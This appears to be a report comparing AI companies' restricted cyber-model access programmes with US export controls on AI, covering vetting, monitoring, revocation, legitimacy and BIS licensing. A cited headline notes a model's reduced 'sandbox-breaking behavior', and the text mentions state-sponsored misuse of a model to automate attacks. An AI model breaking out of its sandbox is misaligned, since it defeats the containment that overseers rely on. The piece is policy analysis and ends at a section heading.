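# Company access programmes and export controls as ways of governing access to powerful AI

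## What are the two ways of controlling access, and how can they be compared?

AI access controls are rules about who may use a model, for what purpose and with which restrictions. Two kinds now apply to the most capable models. In a vendor access programme, an AI company decides which customers may use a restricted model, or one with fewer refusals. Under an export control, a state requires permission before listed goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or persons. The two kinds overlapped in June 2026, when the United States applied export controls to two models that the American company Anthropic had already released.

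Both systems exist because a request reveals little about the person making it. A mail server's maintainer and a thief might each paste the server's source code into a model and ask where an attacker could get in, and the same answer would help both. Finding exploitable flaws in software is therefore a dual-use capability, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful ends.

Anthropic's Claude models have been used both to protect the Firefox browser and to build attacks on it. In Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Brian Grinstead of Mozilla, which makes Firefox, describes a year of hardening the browser with successive Claude models. One of them, Claude Mythos Preview, turned a set of Firefox flaws into 181 usable attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous flagship, according to Schneier on Security's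 essay *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (April 2026). The essay presents such figures with caution, which is justified because Anthropic had not published how often the model raised false alarms, and the security company Aisle reproduced many of the published examples with smaller, cheaper, public models. Even before Mythos, in late 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets, according to Anthropic.

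### Safeguards, customer checks and the place where the model runs

A company can try to deal with dual use inside the product, through safeguards (the refusals, filters and monitoring it uses to stop harmful use). For example, in November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On Fable, the widely available version, automated classifiers block penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weak points) and exploit generation (writing code that takes advantage of a flaw). An older model, Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead. Mythos has fewer of these blocks, and organisations have to apply for it.

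The safeguards seem to account for a good deal of the gap between an ordinary model and a restricted one. In Anthropic's own test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Help Net Security reports, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them again, and the company's Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards switched off. (Published flaws may have been in the training data of both, so neither figure says much about flaws nobody has found yet.)

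Filters that work by topic block defenders as well as attackers. Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and says the protection is as robust as before. That may well be true, but the count cannot establish it, because blocks fall both when a filter gets better at recognising harmless requests and when it gets laxer.

Information about the customer might help when the request itself reveals nothing. A know-your-customer check verifies who a customer is and what the service is for, as banks do. Companies use such checks to decide who gets a less restricted model, and export rules rely on them too. Under a US rule of November 2026 on advanced chips, suppliers are expected to keep records of how foreign data centres vet their own customers, including whether those customers have owners tied to China and certain other countries.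 National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, this raises a red flag that the exporter has to resolve before going ahead. The same kind of check can therefore be used to establish quite different things, either what a customer intends to do or who owns it.

All of this assumes that someone still controls the user's access to the model. With remote access, a customer uses the model over a network while its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, stay on the company's servers. The company can log what customers ask, block some requests, and cut off a customer. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model without the company's external filters, and the company cannot take the copy back.

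Anthropic has done each of these. It blocks requests on Fable, as described above. When it released version 5 of Mythos and Fable in June 2026, it said it would keep prompts and responses for 30 days to look for misuse. Business customers disliked this. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* describes the compromise that followed in November. Customers may store the records on their own servers, and automated checks look for signs of attacks. Anthropic receives an alert but cannot read the data behind it. How much a provider sees therefore depends partly on what its customers will accept. Anthropic also switched customers off after the June order, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It announced the shutdown the same day.

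Vendor access programmes govern only models whose weights the vendor keeps private, not open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, puts some open models close to the leading closed ones on cybersecurity tests, although the closed models still had the deepest ability to reason about exploits. If the open models catch up, controlling who may use the closed ones will protect less.

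"Remote access" has a second meaning, which causes confusion. In chip regulation it means renting computing power in someone else's data centre, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Someone who rents chips can choose which model to run on them, whereas someone who uses a hosted model gets that model's answers, under whatever safeguards the host applies. The November 2026 rule is about renting chips.

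### Why both systems reached AI models in 2026

Neither system was new. OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages in 2019 because it worried about disinformation. The United States has progressively tightened export controls on advanced chips since October 2022. In January 2025, it also created an export classification for certain model weights under the AI Diffusion Rule. The next administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that most of the rule, including the classification for weights, formally ended in November 2026.

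AI models became more capable in 2026, and Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. It limited the model to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. Organisations that may use a restricted model before the public does, or instead of it, are often called trusted partners. OpenAI set up a comparable scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. In June, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale with added safeguards. The US government considered a way around those safeguards a matter of national security and responded with export law, which works through licences, the state's permission for controlled exports. Export law can also apply inside the country, where releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person counts as a "deemed export".

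The main dates are these.

- **April 2026:** Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and restricts it to the Glasswing organisations.
- **2 June:** The White House publishes an executive order on advanced AI. It provides for a voluntary preview of some models by the US government before any trusted partner sees them.
- **12 June:** Three days after the launch of Fable 5, the Commerce Department directs Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. Anthropic disables both models for every customer, a step that the directive itself did not order, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out.
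- **30 June:** The government lifts the controls, according to Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Users begin to regain access the next day, and Mythos 5 returns to a smaller group than before.
- **9 November:** Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 and widens the circle of companies, American and foreign, that may use Mythos, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.
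- **19 November:** The US rule on renting advanced chips takes effect.

### Legitimacy, accountability and oversight

The two systems can be compared by how well they distinguish attackers from defenders, but a system could do this reasonably well and still give people no reason to accept its decisions and no way to contest them. RUSI sees having tiers of access as less of a problem than making them accountable: someone has to set the boundaries, the criteria should be public, and people who are excluded need some recourse. Recourse means a way for an affected person to have a decision explained, reviewed or reversed. Three standards help separate these issues.

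Legitimacy is whether those affected have good reason to accept a body's right to decide. Scholars of the European Union have had to divide this idea into parts, because the EU makes binding rules without a government that voters elect directly. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf separated input legitimacy, which comes from people's participation in making the rules, from output legitimacy, which comes from rules that solve people's problems. Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013) added throughput legitimacy, which comes from a competent, open and answerable process. Input legitimacy therefore concerns who authorised a decision, throughput legitimacy how the body makes it, and output legitimacy how well it works.

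Participation, results and procedure do not trade off evenly. On the usual account, good results can make up for thin participation, and strong participation for poor results. *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt and Wood, 2019) argues that good procedure, or throughput, cannot make up for bad results or for citizens' absence, while bad procedure can cast doubt on everything else. This matters for a company because nobody elected it to guard the world's software, so its claim to legitimacy has to depend heavily on results, which leaves it vulnerable if they are poor. Scharpf's *No Exit from the Euro Rescuing Trap* applies the distinction between input (participation) and output (results) to the period from 2007 to 2012, when average trust in the EU fell from 57% to 33%.

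The complaint about Glasswing in Schneier on Security is mostly about input. Schneier on Security argues that Anthropic appears to be acting responsibly, but that it alone chose which critical systems would get their defences first, and that the people harmed when it misses a flaw in a hospital's software had no say. A sceptic could answer that Schmidt and Scharpf were writing about governments, and that a business does not normally need a mandate to turn a customer away. How far a company with a model like Mythos resembles an ordinary business is disputed, and Schmidt and Scharpf's terms do not settle it.

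Accountability is a narrower concept. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. His definition requires all of these elements. Publishing a policy is transparency, which gives a forum information but does not create one, and asking outsiders for their views beforehand is consultation.

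Bovens notes that the consequences need not come from the forum itself. An ombudsman, for example, usually cannot enforce anything, but can expose a failing to a parliament that can. An AI auditor without the power to fine might therefore still be part of a working arrangement, provided someone with power reads the report. Bovens also allows that an actor may impose the obligation on itself, as with voluntary audits. That helps AI companies claim to be accountable, though a company that can end the audit whenever it likes may not be under much obligation.

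Schmidt and Wood count accountability as one component of throughput legitimacy, so in their scheme the first standard partly contains the second. The two are still worth separating, because a customer who is refused access may have a good forum to complain to even if nobody authorised the system.

Oversight is continuing inspection of a decision-maker by someone outside it. The overseer watches while decisions are being made, and may have no power beyond inspection. For Bovens, accountability comes afterwards, when the actor has to answer for what it did, although the prospect of having to answer also affects behaviour beforehand.

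A system for allocating something can have legitimate authority, oversight or accountability without having all three. Suppose forty flats share twenty-five parking spaces, and the residents elect a neighbour to allocate them. Her authority is legitimate, but she keeps the list private and doesn't have to give reasons, so there is no oversight and, until the next election, no accountability. Now suppose the landlord replaces her with a firm without asking the residents, and pays an outside surveyor to read the firm's records every month. The firm has oversight but isn't accountable, because the surveyor can only take notes, and it lacks legitimacy because the residents never agreed to it. If a tenant who gets no space can then take the firm to a tribunal that demands reasons and awards money, the firm becomes accountable as well, but its authority still comes only from the landlord.

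### An applicant

A hypothetical US security-testing firm employs twelve people, including a Canadian analyst on a work visa. Clinics and regional banks pay the firm to break into their systems and report how it did so. The firm wants a model with fewer refusals because Fable blocks penetration testing and exploit generation, which make up most of what the firm sells.

A vendor access programme would check whether the firm is what it claims to be and whether its clients have agreed to the tests. The June directive instead restricted access by the analyst's nationality. If the firm had been a Mythos customer that month, the order would have allowed eleven of its people to keep using the model, but not the analyst. In practice, all twelve would have lost access, like everybody else. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig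 wrote that AI developers and their customers need to consider whether they should have internal controls for evaluating users' nationality, which a twelve-person firm probably lacks.

The firm also doesn't look much like the large vendors that Anthropic chose for Glasswing. But its clients run medical device firmware and regional banking systems, the sort of software that Schneier on Security raises concerns about. Mythos is likely to be weakest by itself in these fields, and an attacker who knows them could get the most out of it there. The essay recommends wider access for specialists in those fields, and this firm would be an obvious candidate if it could get through the application.

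## How does an AI company decide who gets access?

The twelve-person firm can apply to two vendor access programmes, OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. But for its earlier scheme, Project Glasswing, Anthropic picked the members itself. The companies revise their rules often, sometimes within weeks. The rules below are as they stood at the start of December 2026.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

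OpenAI began with Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals who passed an automated identity check got fewer refusals, and a limited set of organisations got more permissive models. In April OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). The scheme is now part of Daybreak, which OpenAI launched in May and split into two tiers, Blue and Red, on 10 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026).

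OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of what approval changes. A user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers a scanner or detection rules instead. With Trusted Access, the same model writes the exploit but won't run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber also builds the live attack and reports breaking into a test server.

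At the time, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5, and not much more capable. By contrast, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, specifically to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*). OpenAI says it beats the company's general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse. This comparison rests on internal benchmarks and comes from CyberScoop's reporting, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. If it is right, an applicant who fails to get the most restricted model loses some capability as well as convenience.

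The effect of Blue approval depends on the model. OpenAI reduces refusals for Blue users on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On GPT-6 Astra, Blue users have the standard safeguards unless their organisation also holds Red approval. On GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reduces refusals only with Red approval. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Blue approval put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can run open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

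Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan and turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and sign-in codes sent by email or text. OpenAI also requires a physical security key, a small device that stores a credential nobody can copy from it. These security rules make sense because anyone who steals an approved account also gets its access. Applicants verify their identity after setting up security, but completing both steps does not guarantee admission. OpenAI says it also considers risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, but it does not say how much each factor counts.

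### Anthropic's two routes

In June 2026 Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the roughly 50 it had picked for Project Glasswing in April. The new members came from over 15 countries, and many worked in industries the original group mostly lacked, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) identifies the common factor as the damage an attack on the organisation's code could do. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, but it did not explain how it reached that figure. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got the model.

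Others can apply to the Cyber Verification Program. Until October it had a single level and reduced blocks only on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three tiers, all including the latest Mythos models, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. An independent researcher with a paid plan can therefore apply to use a newer version of the model that Anthropic withheld from the public in April, although the safeguards still depend on the tier.

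| Tier | Who can apply | Intended work | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals, organisations, governments | Code review, malware analysis, incident response | Standard safeguards stay on several newer models |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development | GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals, organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | No default cap on users |
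| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development | Up to 75 users |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 users; review together with the US government |

Anthropic moved the members it had originally chosen for Glasswing into Specialized Access, the top tier of the open programme, without making them seek new approval for current models.

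In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it fails), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also bars any request that states a malicious intent, though attackers can avoid this rule by not stating theirs. Approval changes only the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's biology filters stay on in every tier, so the programme doesn't help a biologist whose research triggers them.

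### From application to revocation

Both programmes follow roughly the same seven steps: application, identity check, stated purpose, decision, technical grant, monitoring and revocation.

The customer's management submits the application. At Anthropic, an owner or administrator files a single application for the organisation. At OpenAI, any employee can start one, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. Both companies publish instructions, and Anthropic lets applicants download a copy of what they sent and the terms they accepted. That copy could be useful if the two sides later disagree about what the customer disclosed.

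Both companies use the same contractor, Persona, to check identity. An applicant to Anthropic shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and an organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, Persona holds the images, while Anthropic sets the rules for their use and can look at the records when it needs to. For organisations applying to Daybreak, Persona runs a "Know Your Business" check, the company equivalent of a know-your-customer check. These checks can establish that a person or business exists and matches its documents, but they give very little indication of what the applicant will do with the model.

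The evidence about purpose is weaker, because much of it is the applicant's own description of its work. Anthropic asks for more evidence at Red Team level, such as professional certificates, a redacted test report or an entry in a public registry. It prefers sources it can check independently, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. But it asks the organisation to attest that its security controls exist, including background checks on staff. OpenAI says it may ask about an organisation's capabilities and planned workflows, but it has no comparable public list of the evidence it accepts.

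After Persona's check, OpenAI carries out what its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* calls "internal eligibility and suitability checks", and tells the organisation whether it qualifies for Blue, Red or both. Anthropic makes its own decisions for the two lower tiers, but reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government. It does not say which agency takes part or whether that agency can block an applicant.

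Anthropic used to say more about its reasons. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed five factors that could keep an organisation out:

- the nature of its work
- whether Anthropic could verify it
- the legal environment it operates in, including the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access
- who its work ultimately serves
- the tier it wants

By early December the list was no longer on the page. Under the fourth factor, Anthropic said it took a more cautious approach to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), by contrast, mentions defence and law enforcement organisations among Daybreak's users. Anthropic might therefore have doubts about a police contractor that OpenAI would treat as an ordinary customer, which suggests that these decisions involve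 views about who ought to have such tools as well as estimates of risk.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, though it says Red Team reviews are running late because of demand. Specialized Access has no target. Successful applicants get an e-mail. In one that an applicant made public, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic says it has adjusted the safeguards on the named accounts to allow the uses the applicant described. The applicant's description therefore also defines what the approval covers.

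The next step is a technical grant of access, in which the customer makes part of the decision. Anthropic issues the grant to an organisation, whose administrator assigns it to workspaces (the separate areas into which a customer divides its account) or to staff roles. In the higher tiers, the administrator may add only people from the team named in the application. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default, and the customer's administrators switch it on for chosen users or projects. Neither company describes approving each employee individually. If a customer adds someone it shouldn't have, the AI company may learn of it only from that person's requests, if at all.

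Monitoring depends on what the vendor can see. Anthropic makes data retention a condition of the Cyber Verification Program, and by default a person must be able to review the automated warnings. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support such reviews, so the programme is mostly unavailable there. Organisations with an exemption can use the programme for internal work without Anthropic keeping their data. OpenAI treats zero data retention as a separate request. For GPT-6 Cyber, it generally requires customers with zero retention to set up an extra system called Private Safety Processing, and it has made the model check in with OpenAI more often when a request looks high-risk. The companies publish these conditions, but not how many customers are exempt or how many warnings a person reads.

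A company can withdraw access because it judges that a customer has broken its rules, but customers can also lose access without any suspicion of misuse. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. If a customer exceeds its user limit, its workspaces automatically lose access to the programme until the number falls, according to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*. An individual Daybreak user can lose approval by switching off Advanced Account Security. When OpenAI corrected a technical fault in its verification process, it removed access from the affected Blue accounts. It apologised for what it called its own error, but the users had to apply again, with no guarantee of regaining access. OpenAI did not say how many users were affected.

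### The twelve-person firm applies

The security-testing firm needs Red Team Access from Anthropic, because Defense Access does not cover penetration testing. If it has no industry accreditation and no recent credit for discovering a published flaw, Anthropic has a separate list of requirements for small firms like this one. The business must be at least a year old and have public information about its services. At least two of its testers need offensive security certificates, and it must supply a redacted contract, a test report or a client reference from the past 12 months. The firm could plausibly meet these requirements, but the security controls might be harder, since it must also attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic.

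Unlike the June directive, the published requirements for Red Team Access do not mention nationality, so the Canadian analyst would take one of the 75 places like anyone else.

Even after approval, the firm could not use the model for its main business, testing other organisations' systems, because Anthropic's approval covers security work only on an organisation's own systems. It would have to apply again to offer a "managed service". Its staff could then use Claude on a clinic's network, provided that the clinic received only finished work that the staff had reviewed and never saw the model's raw output. Anthropic aims to decide these applications in about a week. Based on the published targets, the firm would wait around three weeks in total, and probably longer while Red Team reviews are running late. It could use Defense Access in the meantime if it qualified.

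The firm's position at OpenAI is less clear. It would need Daybreak Red, which requires the organisation to apply, so an employee could not apply alone instead. The firm would fill in the intake form, complete Persona's business check and, if OpenAI approved it, enforce single sign-on, where staff reach every tool through one company login. But the rules on use seem to conflict. OpenAI allows customers to test systems they do not own if they have explicit authorisation, which the firm's clients give. It also limits Daybreak to internal security work and specifically excludes "externally offered security services", which fairly describes what the firm sells. OpenAI directs customers with outward-facing work to a separate Daybreak Partner Program. The firm would be wise to ask which rule applies before filling in the form.

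Anthropic's process involves more paperwork, but the firm can at least work out beforehand whether it has a chance.

### Hand-picked partners and open application

When OpenAI expanded Trusted Access in April, about a week after Glasswing began, it said it wanted to avoid "arbitrarily deciding" who gets access for legitimate use, and promised clear, objective criteria and more automation. The essay *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, whose author helped design Meta's Oversight Board, reads this as an indirect attack on Anthropic for hand-picking its partners. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) also contrasts the two companies, and describes OpenAI as moving from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them.

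The contrast was real in April but is now much weaker. Both companies take applications for their broader tiers and keep tighter control over their top tiers. GPT-6 Cyber went first to a limited number of Red customers. Anthropic publishes a more detailed list of acceptable evidence than OpenAI, but warns that matching the list does not guarantee approval.

OpenAI's present rules are also difficult to judge against its own standard. Age, a verified identity and a physical key are fairly objective criteria, but a reviewer has to judge an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", and two reasonable reviewers could disagree about a twelve-person firm. When an individual fails verification, OpenAI's support staff cannot override the result or give details of the checks behind it, so the applicant cannot tell whether the decision was arbitrary, although it may well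 be sound.

Hand-picking partners can make sense when a company can serve only a few organisations. The maker of an operating system can protect far more people with one patch than most applicants could, and the company can invite it without waiting for it to apply. However, a company that picks its own partners tends to choose organisations it already knows. Open applications address that problem but favour organisations with certificates and enough staff to handle the paperwork, so a water utility with a single IT employee may never apply, even if it badly needs the help.

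OpenAI has partly acknowledged this. In September it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders with few resources. Its priorities include water systems, electric grids, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. This is sensible, but it means OpenAI is choosing which defenders to help first, much as Anthropic did with Glasswing.

### What the companies publish about admissions

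Few admission figures are public, and the two companies count different things. Glasswing had about 200 members after the June expansion. Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). One of them, the data management company Rubrik, identified itself, and the group also includes government organisations, according to other outlets' reporting cited by Quartz (2026). OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names the first organisations in Trusted Access.

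By September OpenAI counted thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. Its goal in April had been thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, so the programme has grown. There may be fewer than 2,000 organisations, because one company can have several workspaces. Anthropic has given no equivalent number for the Cyber Verification Program.

Both schemes are small compared with the need Anthropic described in June, when it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would likely require the most advanced cyber tools. Even if the number is only 200,000, Glasswing had reached about one in a thousand of them.

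Neither company publishes how many applications it receives or refuses, how those figures break down by tier, country or size of applicant, or how many approvals it has withdrawn. Anthropic publishes target times for its decisions but not its actual times. In July, it said in *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* that it expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake, but it didn't estimate how often. The companies disclose more about results, such as the more than 10,000 serious flaws that Glasswing's partners had found by June.

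Some secrecy about screening is justified, because an impostor who knew exactly which documents satisfied a reviewer could forge them. This doesn't justify withholding totals, such as the share of small testing firms that Anthropic turned down last quarter. That figure would be of almost no use to an attacker, but it would help a twelve-person firm decide whether to apply.

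## How does an export control decide who gets access?

The US government publishes some of the totals that the AI companies don't. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls on dual-use items, processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. An exporter of ordinary goods can usually tell from the rules whether it has to apply for a licence. It is much harder to tell whether the rules cover someone typing a question into a hosted AI model, though most of BIS's advice since 2009 suggests that they don't.

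### Item, destination, user and use

Congress granted export control powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises them through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover items of US origin, anything shipped from the United States, and some foreign products made with American content or technology. Most exports of these items need no licence. Whether an export needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

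An exporter starts with the Commerce Control List, where every item has a code. The government created the code 4E091 for model weights in 2025, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. The exporter then checks the item's reasons for control against a chart of countries.

One entry on the list is closely related to the work of security-testing firms. It covers technology for developing "intrusion software" (roughly, programs that get past a computer's defences to take data or run commands). BIS requires a licence to send this technology to any country except Canada, but since 2022 an exception for cybersecurity has removed the requirement for many recipients. An exporter cannot use the exception if it has reason to know that the recipient will act on a system without the owner's permission. The entry does not cover information shared to get a flaw fixed or to respond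 to an attack. Export law already distinguishes authorised from unauthorised testing, much as the AI companies do, though it leaves exporters to judge their own customers.

The last two checks, on user and use, can catch items that are not on the list. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that cannot receive some or all American items without a licence, and it restricts anything an exporter knows is headed for uses such as chemical weapons or foreign military intelligence. BIS can still grant licences, and how often it does depends heavily on who is in government. By BIS's count, the Biden administration granted over 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, and the Trump administration granted 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025. The periods differ in length, but not by nearly enough to explain the fall, and the statute had not changed.

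### What happens to an application

Title 50 of the *United States Code* forbids any fee for a licence application and requires other departments to take part in decisions "as appropriate". It also requires BIS to tell applicants why it denied a licence, which is more than OpenAI promises an individual who fails its identity check.

CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of technology exporters by a Washington think tank, sets out the timetable for a licence application. BIS has nine days for an initial review, after which it may refer the application to other departments, usually Defense, State and Energy, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee and then, if necessary, to an Advisory Committee on Export Policy. BIS must resolve the application or refer it to the president within 90 days of receiving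 it, although a few periods don't count towards that limit, such as time spent waiting for the applicant to answer a question.

BIS says its 62-day average for 2025 is well under 90 days and close to the 2024 average of 60 days, despite a 43-day government shutdown. Critics compare the 2025 average with that of 2023, which was 38 days, when BIS processed about a quarter more applications. In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators cite reports that BIS is holding routine applications indefinitely, and say the Commerce Department has lost roughly 20% of its staff.

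Both sides may be right, because an average over finished applications excludes those still pending. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) reports cases pending for one to two years, and most of the companies surveyed said comparable licences used to take one to three months. Only 30% thought BIS kept to its own procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent. The surveyed companies trade with China, where licensing is most contentious, so their experience is probably worse than the typical exporter's.

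Denials are harder to count. BIS approved 85% of nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026). The rest include applications that BIS returned without a decision, so the denial rate was below 15%. The state publishes more about admissions than the AI companies do. However, BIS's account of licensing in its 2025 report gives only the volume and average processing time, and omits the approval and denial rates that applicants would most like to know.

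After approval, the government checks where some of the goods ended up. BIS completed 1,840 such checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, all but 54 after shipment. An inspector can visit a factory and count the machines, but can check on an exploit that a model wrote last month only if someone kept the logs.

The penalties for violating export controls are far heavier than those in a vendor access programme, where the worst a company normally does is cut the customer off. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, and the civil maximum can reach twice the value of the transaction. In February 2026 BIS imposed the maximum, $252 million, on Applied Materials for exporting chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List. Software exports can be penalised too. Cadence Design Systems paid $95 million in 2025 over exports of chip-design software and hardware to listed parties in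 China.

### Deemed exports

The EAR treat a company's release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Showing someone a design or explaining it aloud can count as a release. The rule does not cover compiled software, so a foreign employee may be free to run a program even if she needs a licence to read its source code. Permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so the rule mostly affects people on temporary visas.

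Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes how an employer gets a licence to share controlled technology with a foreign employee. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will be passed on. The employer has to keep the employee away from the controlled work until officials decide. Exceptions let nationals of partner countries receive certain technology without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, the largest group of foreign-trained elite AI researchers.

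Chipmakers, aircraft manufacturers and universities have worked under these rules for decades. They write technology control plans, which set out who may see what, how the employer screens staff and how it keeps everyone else out. Just Security recommends that AI labs do the same and also log what goes into and comes out of their internal models, because a model can produce controlled information that was never in any file. The article also recommends that employers consider a person's contacts and conduct instead of relying on nationality alone, as the separate rules on arms exports already allow in some cases.

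### Is-informed letters

BIS can also create a licence requirement by writing to a single company. Several sections of the EAR let it tell an exporter that a particular transaction needs a licence because of the risk of a forbidden use. Section 744.22(b), for example, concerns diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown explains on Mondaq that the Commerce Department cited this power in its June letter to Anthropic, along with another that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

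A letter is faster than a published rule because it only has to describe one company's products. BIS can even notify the company orally, as long as it confirms the notice in writing within two working days. Drafting a rule that works for every exporter and getting the departments to agree on it takes longer. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would replace the AI Diffusion Rule, and the replacement took a year and a half. WilmerHale sees signs of a split between agencies in BIS's unusual statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the replacement. Public comment need not delay a rule, since BIS can put it into force first and invite comments afterwards, as it did in November 2026.

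BIS does not have to publish these letters either. Its annual report lists the 2025 restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip among the year's achievements but leaves it out of its list of regulatory changes. BIS had imposed the restriction by letter, and the public found out because Nvidia told its investors. Secrecy can be reasonable if publishing the grounds for a restriction would point attackers to a weakness. But a competitor with a similar product never sees the letter, so it cannot tell whether its own product will be restricted next. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead use a holding category on the control list, code 0Y521, to publish the technical thresholds that worry it, so that all AI developers could check their products against them.

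### Validated end-users

Most export licensing is done transaction by transaction, whereas a vendor access programme approves the customer. The closest equivalent in export law is the validated end-user programme, which, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026), lets approved applicants receive certain dual-use items without a BIS licence. The foreign recipient goes through one thorough review, and its suppliers can then ship the approved items without applying each time.

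The review covers some of the same things OpenAI and Anthropic ask about, including the applicant's business, record and ability to comply. The applicant also has to accept visits by US officials. A committee of several departments decides, and the regulations require a unanimous vote to admit a recipient but only a majority to remove one. BIS publishes the names of those admitted and the items they may receive. Anthropic, by comparison, decides on most applications alone and declined to name the organisations it added to Glasswing in June.

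A recipient can still lose its approval under this programme for reasons unrelated to its behaviour. On 2 September 2025 BIS published a notice revoking the status of facilities in China, and three of them lost it at the end of the year, though they had about four months' warning. In its annual report BIS describes this as closing a loophole for Korean- and Taiwanese-owned chip factories, and it does not accuse them of diverting anything.

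The general authorisation programme once had a version for data centres. The AI Diffusion Rule divided it into two types, each with its own security and access conditions, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The November 2026 rule abolished the data-centre authorisation but kept the general programme, so the United States now has no standing scheme for approving trusted foreign users of advanced AI.

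### The rule on model weights

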